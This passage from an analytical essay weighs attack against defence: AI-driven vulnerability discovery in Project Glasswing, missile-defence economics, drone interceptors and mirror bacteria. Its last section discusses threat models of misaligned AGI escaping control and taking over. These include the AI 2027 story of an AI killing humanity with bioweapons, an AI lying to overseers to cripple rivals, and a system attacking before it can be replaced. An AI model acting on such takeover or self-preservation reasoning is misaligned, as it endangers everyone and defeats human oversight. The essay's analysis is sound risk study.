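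The number of flaws can also grow. Mozilla acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as AI finds old ones. Mozilla considers it essential that humans can still understand browsers and operating systems.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition unusually well because Mozilla pays people to work on it, controls its releases, and updates the browser automatically by default.

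### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public. By 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

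Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' figures. Anthropic publishes more about its own search of open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by an AI model | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of those suspected |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
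| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of those suspected |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. A patch counts once the maintainers have released it, even if few users have installed it.

The 94% also makes the results look better than they are, because it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms prioritised the most serious suspected flaws, so the rate may be different for the other 31,000 or so. The model is worse at judging how severe a flaw is than whether it exists. Of 1,752 flaws that it had rated high or critical by May, reviewers found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 deserved either rating.

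Repairs have been slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Over the next 164 days, reports rose by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if no new reports came in.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle reports were already overloaded. The first reason was much weaker by November. By convention, a finder can publish a flaw after 90 days, and every report sent by 22 May had passed that point by the end of August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of the reports, although some have since turned out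 to be duplicates.

### Can outsiders trust the data?

By June, Schneier had become much more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called Glasswing a fantastic public relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He noted that almost nothing had been patched, said something about the data was "fishy", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

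Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of flaws that nobody has fixed. It has tried to make its claims checkable later by publishing a *hash* of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. Changing the description would change the hash, so a match can prove that Anthropic had a particular finding when the hash appeared online. Outsiders can't check for a match until they have the description, and a match doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious.

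In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by the security company VulnCheck, Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixes, but he includes only those shown in the public list of hashes. Anthropic's dashboard showed a total of 629 on the same date. Garrity is right that both numbers are small compared with 37,966.

His reading of the duplicates is less convincing. The number on the list rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which he takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase suggests that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice. Anthropic removed these duplicates from its totals in November, and three of those totals fell as a result.

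### Why repairs did not speed up

With AI, searching for flaws takes little human effort because a computer can examine a thousand programs at once. Fixing a flaw still requires someone who knows what the program is supposed to do and can tell whether a change will break something else. For many open-source programs, that person is a volunteer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its flaw reports more slowly.

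Large companies rely on these volunteers' work, but each can free-ride by leaving others to pay them. Companies have more reason to repair code they own. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, its customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to companies fixing their own code, without first reporting a flaw to somebody else.

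In October 2026 Anthropic began offering maintainers free scans. The reports go out without human review, which removes one bottleneck by leaving maintainers to check the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings."

An early test of AI security scans was encouraging. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical from 48 projects. They judged 85 worth reporting, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

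curl had a different experience. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes receiving 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email in November. His team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk, and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

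The two results conflict less than they appear to. The testers looked at the findings that the scanner rated most serious, whereas it had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. curl had also raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, and it is one of the most thoroughly checked programs of its kind. In May, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*, Mythos had found a single low-severity flaw in curl, and Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". AI search probably adds most in programs that few people have examined, but those programs are also the least likely to have a team of seven to handle the reports.

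Even harmless findings take time to handle. Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days to spare his team, and he complained that the reports were far too long. When he wrote his account, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

Once released, a patch still has to reach devices. Anthropic's search found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, but a camera or router that contains wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its maker sends out an update, and some makers have stopped supporting old models.

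Owners often fail to install even urgent updates. In August 2024 SonicWall released a fix for a flaw in its firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. Criminals were exploiting the flaw by September. In December, according to figures cited by SANS, a security training organisation, at least 48,933 of the devices were still unpatched and reachable from the internet. Many small firms with these firewalls have no security staff, and installing an update can mean switching off the only connection their employees use to work from home.

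Some protections do not depend on any particular patch. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, safer default settings, and detailed records that help spot an intruder. Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to get into the compartment and another to get out.

### Rewriting programs in safer languages

Preventing whole classes of flaws would be better than repairing them one at a time. Many serious flaws arise because the languages C and C++ let a program read or write memory it should not touch. *Memory-safe* languages, such as Rust, automatically prevent most of these mistakes. The obstacle used to be the cost of rewriting millions of lines of old code, which AI has greatly reduced. In July 2026, a port of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days.

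Checking such a port takes much longer than writing it. A person carefully reading 500 lines an hour would need more than 1,000 hours, about half a working year, to read that much code once. In practice, developers rely on automatic tests, which cover only what someone thought to test.

Two projects have used AI to rewrite curl in Rust. One reports spending $8,600 to turn 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks. Stenberg is unimpressed. While the AI was working, his team fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version has none of those fixes. He argues that the AI could convert curl only because its developers had already produced the code, documentation and thousands of tests that specify what the program should do.

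He also doubts that a rewrite would remove most of the danger. His team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them (17%). The rest came from other mistakes, such as checking the wrong thing or misunderstanding a rule. curl is a mature program whose developers have spent decades removing memory mistakes, so such mistakes may cause a much larger share of the vulnerabilities in other programs.

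Google began writing most new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages and left much of the old code in place. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. New code tends to contain the most flaws, so changing how programmers write it can help long before anyone replaces the old code. Users still need an update or a new phone to benefit.

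### Letting AI write the patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help in real open-source programs, where the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

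At that price, one task for each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has reported would cost about $770,000. This estimate is crude because some flaws are much harder to fix than others, but even ten times that sum would be small for the companies that depend on the software. In August 2026 Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), so maintainers evidently lack something else more than computing power.

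Open-source projects lack people who can judge whether a patch is right. A patch can pass every test and still break a feature that a hospital uses once a year, and the maintainer will get the blame. Stenberg, who maintains curl, found that a few of the proposed patches were almost exactly what he needed, but more often a person had to analyse the problem and write the fix. Automatic patching will save a lot of work if maintainers learn which patches they can accept after a quick look, but much less if they have to examine each one as carefully as a stranger's code.

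DARPA also had the finalists publish their systems, so anyone can run and improve them. This suits decentralised defence better than a service that its owner can withdraw, although most of the systems relied on AI models that companies sell access to.

### What a proof covers

*Formal verification* goes further than testing. A test checks a program on particular inputs, while a formal proof shows that it behaves correctly on every input that satisfies stated assumptions. If *A* stands for the assumptions, *f* for the program and *S* for the specification, the proof establishes that

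for every input *x*, if *A*(*x*) is true, then *S*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true

A small program can check each step of the proof, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. This could ease the shortage of reviewers, because people would only need to read the specification and the assumptions, which may be far shorter than the code.

Proving that software meets its specification has taken a great deal of work. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, did this in 2009 for about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to roughly 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At the same ratio, a proof for curl would run to over four million lines. AI may make such proofs practical, but curl changes about eleven times a day, and any change can require new proof work.

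A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a specification requires a sorting program to produce a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody has written down everything that safe behaviour requires of a web browser.

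Verified software can also fail because its proof relies on false assumptions. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for running programs across several computers and found 16 bugs. None were in the verified protocols. They came from false assumptions about other components, mostly where verified code met unverified code. A proof about software normally assumes that the processor works as described, and it does not stop an attacker from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Verification is most promising for small components that do one clear job, such as encryption, and that millions of other programs rely on.

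### Attacks in 2026

VulnCheck identified 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them (0.45%). If AI had already given attackers a large advantage, one might expect criminals to be using many of the flaws it found.

Garrity takes this as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But it could also mean that defenders found and repaired the flaws in time. Two is also not clearly a low number. If attackers exploited 1% of all published flaws, they would be expected to exploit four or five out of 442, with an 18% chance of two or fewer. Exploitation, especially by skilled spies, may also go unnoticed for months.

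The figure also covers only flaws that Anthropic found and somebody made public. It excludes flaws that attackers found with their own AI and kept secret, as well as attacks that need no new flaw, such as those that use a stolen password or an old flaw in a firewall that the owner never updated. The 2026 data are therefore evidence against an immediate collapse of software security, but they cannot show whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

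Researchers disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in the longer run. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation, partly because attacks require creative deception. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from earlier work and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. For example, attackers can choose when and whom to strike, while defenders design the network and can monitor it. A dentist with one old server can make little use of these defensive advantages compared with a bank that has a night shift of analysts.

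### A head start for chosen defenders

Glasswing gave some defenders a powerful tool before most attackers could get it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months.

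Anthropic, a private company, has central control over which organisations get early access. It decides which ones matter most, and nobody outside can appeal if it overlooks one. But the benefits can spread far beyond these partners. Firefox users, for example, benefit from the 271 fixes without needing an account at Anthropic. Judged by how far the benefits spread, giving early access to the makers of widely used software does more for decentralised defence than giving it to an equally large bank that mainly protects itself.

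The arrangement is less helpful to organisations that run their own unusual software, such as a small water company whose control program no partner will repair. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. In August it began letting business customers have its stronger Mythos 5 model scan their code and see the results without using the model directly. This reaches more defenders while keeping the tool from attackers, but customers must show Anthropic their code and can search only in the ways Anthropic permits.

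The head start matters less if Schneier is right that other models find flaws just as well. In that case, attackers may already have similar tools, and restricting Mythos mainly inconveniences defenders who are not partners. If Mythos is far ahead, the restriction gives defenders more time, but it also makes the partners dependent on one supplier. Public models can do useful work in either case, as the first 22 fixes in Firefox showed.

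A head start also leaves the company with a dangerous list of unfixed flaws. As of November, Anthropic had reported nearly 4,500 flaws for which it knew of no patch, and it suspected tens of thousands more. Many are minor or may not be real, but anyone who stole the full reports would get a large supply of zero-day vulnerabilities without searching for them. The list grows when flaws are found faster than people can fix them. Until repairs catch up, Anthropic could probably improve security more by paying maintainers to work through the existing reports than by scanning another thousand programs.

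## Dangers for which no cheap defence is known

Barnett and Scher object that defence would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Mozilla can send repairs to every Firefox user, and reusable respirators are cheap enough to stockpile, but successes in some fields don't resolve this objection. Two of the hardest cases are nuclear missiles, which have threatened cities for over sixty years, and mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet.

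### Nitze's two conditions

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called Star Wars by its critics. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Reagan's arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, gave a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 about moving gradually from nuclear threats to defences. Nitze said such defences had to be survivable because, as Time reported, defences that an enemy could destroy in advance would be tempting targets. They also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that extra defences had to cost less than the extra weapons needed to overwhelm them.

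If extra defences cost more than extra missiles, the attacker could restore the threat by building more of them. Soviet officials argued that SDI would force them to enlarge their missile force, which makes sense only if they expected extra missiles to get through. A week after Nitze's speech, the deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Dam, privately noted that the American government had not worked out how to reconcile SDI with deep cuts in nuclear arms.

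### Why a few missiles require thousands of satellites

A long-range missile is most vulnerable in its first few minutes, while its engines are burning. After that it can release decoys. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) explains that a light decoy follows the same path through space as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow the decoy. To hit the missile earlier, the defender needs an interceptor close to the launch site. Satellites can carry interceptors, but they keep moving, so at any moment most are too far from the launch site.

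Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many satellites this takes. For missiles launched together from a small area, the calculation is roughly

satellites per missile = area the satellites pass over ÷ area one interceptor can reach in time

In one case, a North Korean missile burns for 100 seconds and the defender needs 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor. At 4 km a second, the interceptor can travel 280 km in the remaining 70 seconds, so it can cover about 250,000 square km. Satellites that protect against launches as far north as North Korea's border pass over about 350 million square km. The defender therefore needs about 1,400 satellites for each missile, or 5,600 for a salvo of four, assuming no interceptor misses. The American Physical Society similarly estimated up to 1,600 for one North Korean missile, according to Taxpayers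 for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026).

The area an interceptor can reach grows with the square of the time available, so an attacker benefits greatly from a faster-burning missile. This was the weak point in the best-known argument that SDI could meet Nitze's cost condition. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller defended Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptor satellites. They assumed that 600 seconds would pass between the launch of a Soviet SS-18 missile and the release of its last warhead. But Stein and colleagues calculate that the engines burned for only about 250 seconds, and that nine of the ten warheads would have been released by 595 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin replied to Canavan and Teller that a missile only 5% heavier could burn out in 100 seconds. By the formula above, cutting the time from 600 seconds to 100 would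 multiply the number of satellites needed by about 66.

Brilliant Pebbles was also vulnerable to attack. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that the cost ratio favoured small ground-launched weapons over undefended satellites by about 40 to 1. Wright points out that an attacker could open a gap in the defence by shooting down only the satellites about to pass over the launch site.

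SDI ended in 1993 after spending about $30 billion without putting any interceptors in orbit. Cost was not the only reason, since the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed much of its purpose. But nobody had shown that any of its designs could meet both conditions.

### What Golden Dome might cost

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, which is meant to include interceptors in space. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the space interceptors accounting for 60% of this. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's finding that 7,800 satellites could engage ten intercontinental missiles at once, with two shots at each. The satellites would cost $22 million each and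 last about five years, so the government would need roughly 30,000 of them over the 20 years. Cheaper rockets would reduce the total only slightly, because CBO already assumes low launch prices and launches make up less than 5% of the cost.

These figures allow a rough test of Nitze's cost condition. If the number of satellites grows in proportion to the number of missiles, each extra missile requires another 3,000 satellites over 20 years, costing $66 billion. The price of America's next missile, the Sentinel, is a generous estimate of what the attacker would spend. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the programme would cost about $141 billion for some 650 missiles, including silos and command centres, or a little over $200 million each. The defender would therefore have to spend about 300 times as much as the attacker for each extra missile.

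The ratio depends heavily on the price of a satellite, which nobody knows. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million, a best case they consider unlikely. Even at that price, 1,400 satellites would cost $1.8 billion before launch, about nine times as much as the missile, and the defender would have to replace them every five years. The most favourable case for the defender is Russia's Sarmat, a large missile that probably burns slowly. Stein and colleagues estimate that satellites to engage a field of 34 Sarmats would cost about $4 billion up front, or $120 million per missile. But most of the warheads could still get through, because an interceptor might not arrive until just before the missile released its last warhead.

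A defence that fails Nitze's cost condition may still be worth buying against a much poorer enemy. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so $66 billion is a smaller share of American output than $200 million is of North Korea's. The United States has no such advantage over China. According to CBO, Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) quotes a warning that even if the system could "fully engage" a small attack, it might not "fully defeat" it.

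The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, responded that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon has not published the design. He told Congress in April that he would not produce space-based interceptors if they proved unaffordable.

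The United States already has 44 ground-based interceptors that it could use against a few North Korean missiles. They cost roughly $90 million each, according to The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome*, and the whole system has cost over $40 billion, or more than $900 million per interceptor. They don't have to orbit the Earth, but they attack warheads in space, where they can hit decoys instead.

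### Cheap interceptors in Ukraine

Defenders have a much better cost ratio against the slow attack drones that Russia sends to Ukrainian cities. Most estimates of the price of a Shahed-type drone are between $20,000 and $50,000. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, which is far too expensive for shooting down these drones every night. Ukrainian companies therefore developed small interceptor drones, which sold for roughly $2,000 to $5,000 in 2025. The table uses assumed prices of $35,000 for a Shahed and $2,500 for an interceptor drone, and an assumed hit rate of 50% for interceptors.

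| Attack | Defence | Defender's cost | Defender's cost ÷ attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile, $214 million | Satellites at CBO's price | $66 billion | about 300 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | One Patriot missile | $4 million | about 110 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Two interceptor drones | $5,000 | about 0.14 |

Even if only one interceptor drone in 14 hit, the defender would break even. The calculation leaves out the cost of radar, crews and covering a large country, but it also leaves out the damage a Shahed does when it gets through.

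The difference comes mainly from time and speed. An ordinary Shahed flies at under 200 km an hour and may spend hours over Ukraine, so a defender can wait in its path and try again after a miss. The interceptor only has to be somewhat faster, and ordinary commercial drone parts are good enough for that. The advantage may not last, because Russia has started using jet-powered drones that can outrun many interceptors. Norsk Luftvern's *Golden Dome* (2026) contrasts the race to build the cheapest interceptor with Golden Dome, and reports that Guetlein also considers interception from space a problem of economics and scale, not physics. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that engineers can reverse a bad cost ratio within a few years, but only for slow weapons.

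### Why mirror bacteria might escape existing defences

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would reverse this but otherwise work much like ordinary bacteria.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms could be extraordinarily dangerous, and a 299-page technical report set out their evidence. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises their argument. Much of biology depends on the shape of molecules, so enzymes, cell receptors and important parts of the immune system often fail to recognise mirror molecules, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. People, animals and plants might therefore respond too weakly to an infection.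 Mirror bacteria might also resist many antibiotics, as well as the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria. They would find fewer nutrients they could use, but the scientists judged that a sufficiently robust strain might still survive and spread.

Some defences do not depend on handedness. Air filters physically trap particles, and ultraviolet light should also damage mirror DNA. These defences could protect people indoors, but mirror bacteria that lived in soil and water might infect people, crops and wild animals outdoors. Cutting transmission between people would not end such an outbreak, because people would keep catching the bacteria from the environment. Scientists might develop medicines against mirror bacteria to treat patients, but these would not protect forests.

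Several of the 38 had previously regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, but changed their minds after studying the danger. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They estimated that creating them was at least a decade away and would require large investments. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), which quotes him, adds that preventing it is proving difficult.

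The evidence is still indirect, since nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. British government science advisers pointed out that the reversed structure might help bacteria evade immunity but also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells. To settle the question, an experiment would have to create the organism that the scientists want to avoid.

Scientists also disagree about how much research to restrict. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some want to ban mirror-life research or at least restrict it heavily. Mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the proposed bans would still allow this use. But some of the work that makes these molecules easier to produce might also bring a mirror cell closer. A ban on only the final step would allow most of the work leading up to a mirror cell,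 while an earlier limit could delay useful drugs.

Support for a ban grew in 2026. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios be catastrophic, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. *The Economist* urged governments to refuse to fund such work, monitor orders for unusual ingredients and limit the help that AI systems can give. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. Laboratories are not obliged to follow any of these recommendations.

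### Can strength in one field make up for weakness in another?

In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that fields where defence is easy can compensate for fields where attack is easy. He gave the example of cannons, which made castles obsolete without clearly making warfare as a whole easier for attackers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that secure computers do not seem to make up for weak defences against pathogens, and that physical warfare hugely favours attackers if nuclear weapons are counted.

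Both can be right, depending on what the attacker wants. A conqueror has to defeat an army, cross difficult ground, supply his troops and control a hostile population. If any of these is hard enough, the invasion fails, so mountains can compensate for weak walls. But someone who only wants to kill can choose whichever method works.

A defence in one field can also reduce danger in another if an attack has to pass through both. Suppose an attacker needs to steal a pathogen's design from a laboratory's computers, and better security cuts the chance of success from 50% to 5%. The danger from that attacker falls tenfold, even without better air filters. But a scientist who already knows the design does not need to steal it. If software attacks and pathogens each carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, perfect computer security would leave the 1% from pathogens unchanged.

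Preparations for recovery help make up for missing defences against a wider range of threats. Local power and food supplies could save many lives after a cyberattack, a pandemic or a nuclear war, but they would not rebuild a city or remove mirror bacteria from the soil. Buterin's claim is therefore too general. Strong defences in some fields can reduce the harm from attacks in others and free money for defending against them, but they can't guarantee that a society survives an attack for which it has no defence.

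### How much a narrow ban has to monitor

If only a few dangers lack a defence, a society could ban the technologies that pose them and leave most others alone. But even a narrow ban can require authorities to watch a great many people.

A ban on mirror bacteria would be narrow in both respects today. The research needs specialists, money and unusual ingredients, so funders could refuse grants and suppliers could check certain orders. If 50 laboratories could attempt it, inspecting each one twice a year would take 100 visits. If the tools became so common that 50,000 laboratories could attempt it, the same policy would take 100,000. If people could do it at home, inspectors would have to enter homes or read private messages, which is the surveillance that defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

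Smallpox shows that a narrow restriction can achieve a lot without monitoring everyone. After vaccination eradicated the disease, governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. There have been no outbreaks since, although in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington. Nuclear controls similarly restrict scarce material, but they leave existing arsenals in place, and countries without a missile defence still depend largely on deterring attacks.

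Dangers that require little more than knowledge are much harder to ban. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) saw no sign yet that AI lets individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but they had found no satisfactory response if it ever does. They think it seems impossible at present to prevent access to what AI can teach, because safeguards break easily and open models are close behind commercial ones. They are also unsure about preparing defences, since governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. A narrow ban wouldn't solve this problem, because enforcing it would mean monitoring what a large part of the population learns and does.

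Secret state programmes, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme, are another gap. Mirror bacteria would probably tempt a government less than anthrax did, because a spreading organism that evades immunity would also threaten the government's own population. A government that doubted the danger might still allow the research for prestige or medicine.

Buterin fears that the powers needed to enforce one ban will spread to others. In the same interview he argued that a global authority strong enough to stop superintelligent AI would also be used against technologies he wants, such as genetic enhancement of human intelligence, because many groups would try to seize control of the authority. The danger is greatest where breaking the ban is most rewarding. He noted that an AI one step short of the forbidden kind could earn trillions of dollars. Its regulator would therefore have to overpower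 very rich companies and ambitious states. Mirror bacteria offer no comparable reward, and refusing grants and checking a few suppliers gives officials little power they could use against other research.

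## Defences against advanced AI itself

Defenders can often guess roughly how a human attacker will proceed, but an AI system that surpassed people at science, hacking and planning might attack in a way nobody had prepared for. People might also have used that system, or a similar one, to design their defences.

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues other goals. Some people hope that aligned systems will protect everyone from misaligned ones. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that good people will use powerful good AI to stop bad people from making powerful bad AI.

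### Why good AI might not stop bad AI

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this would work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His simplest objection, made to LeCun in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, is that powerful good AI may not exist, because even a well-meaning owner can't align such a system if nobody has worked out how. But the 2022 essay argues that the world could be in danger even if some AGIs were aligned.

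Widespread defences may not work against advanced AI, because attack may be easier than defence. A hundred aligned AGIs might have to protect every hospital, farm and power station from a single misaligned one that could choose where to strike. Outnumbering the attacker would not be enough if one successful strike could kill most people.

Owners may also refuse to let their systems act. Suppose an aligned AGI tells the company that runs it that a rival's system is about to escape, and that the only way to stop it is to disable the rival's data centre tonight. The managers can't check this before morning, and a misaligned AGI that wanted to cripple a competitor would tell them the same thing, so cautious managers would probably refuse.

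Defenders may need more resources than they can lawfully get, whereas a misaligned AGI could take them. In another essay, which Max Ra quotes, Byrnes writes that an out-of-control AGI has the advantages that it can steal, lie, and start wars or pandemics, and that it does not have to reconcile groups of people who want different things.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines the legal limits in more detail by considering what kind of organisation would run a defensive AI. A private security company can do little outside its clients' own computers. Police have wider powers, but only on their own territory and after somebody breaks a law. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but normally not against its own country's citizens. If an AI gained power entirely through lawful purchases and persuasion, the police might never have grounds to stop it. Its owner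 might also object to any intervention, either because he thought the AI was harmless or because he wanted it to take over.

The law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, hire staff, appear on television and ask the authorities for help, while an escaped AI may have to hide. Legislatures could also authorise an agency in advance to shut down an escaped AI on sight, just as firefighters may break down a door without the owner's consent. But the same post warns that looser rules for defensive AI could threaten citizens, and an agency with such powers would be a form of central control.

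Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve these problems. The remaining options he sees are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, build friendly AGIs that protect the world without letting people correct them, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He considers all of them unlikely.

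His argument is strongest if the first dangerous system is also overwhelmingly powerful. If weaker systems misbehave first, owners and legislators might become much more willing to authorise a defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives a reason to expect such warnings. A misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it within months may attack even if it will probably fail, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Such an attack could still do great damage, and a system that waited would give no warning.

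### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In its worse ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against China and wrongly believes that its AI is aligned. A misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the economy and covers the prairies with factories. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

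In his July 2025 reply, Buterin objected that only the attacker in the story seems to benefit from fast technological progress. He did not dispute the pace itself, which lets scientists cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. Machines that read unfamiliar genetic sequences could also make it hard to infect the world secretly.

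Buterin made a similar argument about software. A powerful tool for finding flaws helps attackers if only they have it, but if everybody has one, developers can fix their programs before releasing them. In the story by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI think at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin argued that if they can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the story depicts. He added that hardware would also need far stricter checks, starting in the factory.

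Buterin aimed to make partial failure likely enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He did not claim that people would easily win a war against it. He excluded mirror life and mosquito-sized killer drones from his argument about biology, though he thought neither could give an attacker a sudden, clean victory. Even deterrence requires that Consensus-1 not control all local security forces, not be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, and not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

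Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the story, and that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare against any particular attack. But he expected no such rival to exist, because he thought the leading companies and their AIs would have bought, partnered with or crushed their competitors by 2028.

The two men also had different standards of success, because defences that prevent a clean victory may not prevent defeat. Kokotajlo gave the example of a France whose power grid can resist superintelligent hackers, but which still has to fight an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies together. Secure software would help France in that war, but it would not make up for the lack of a comparable army.

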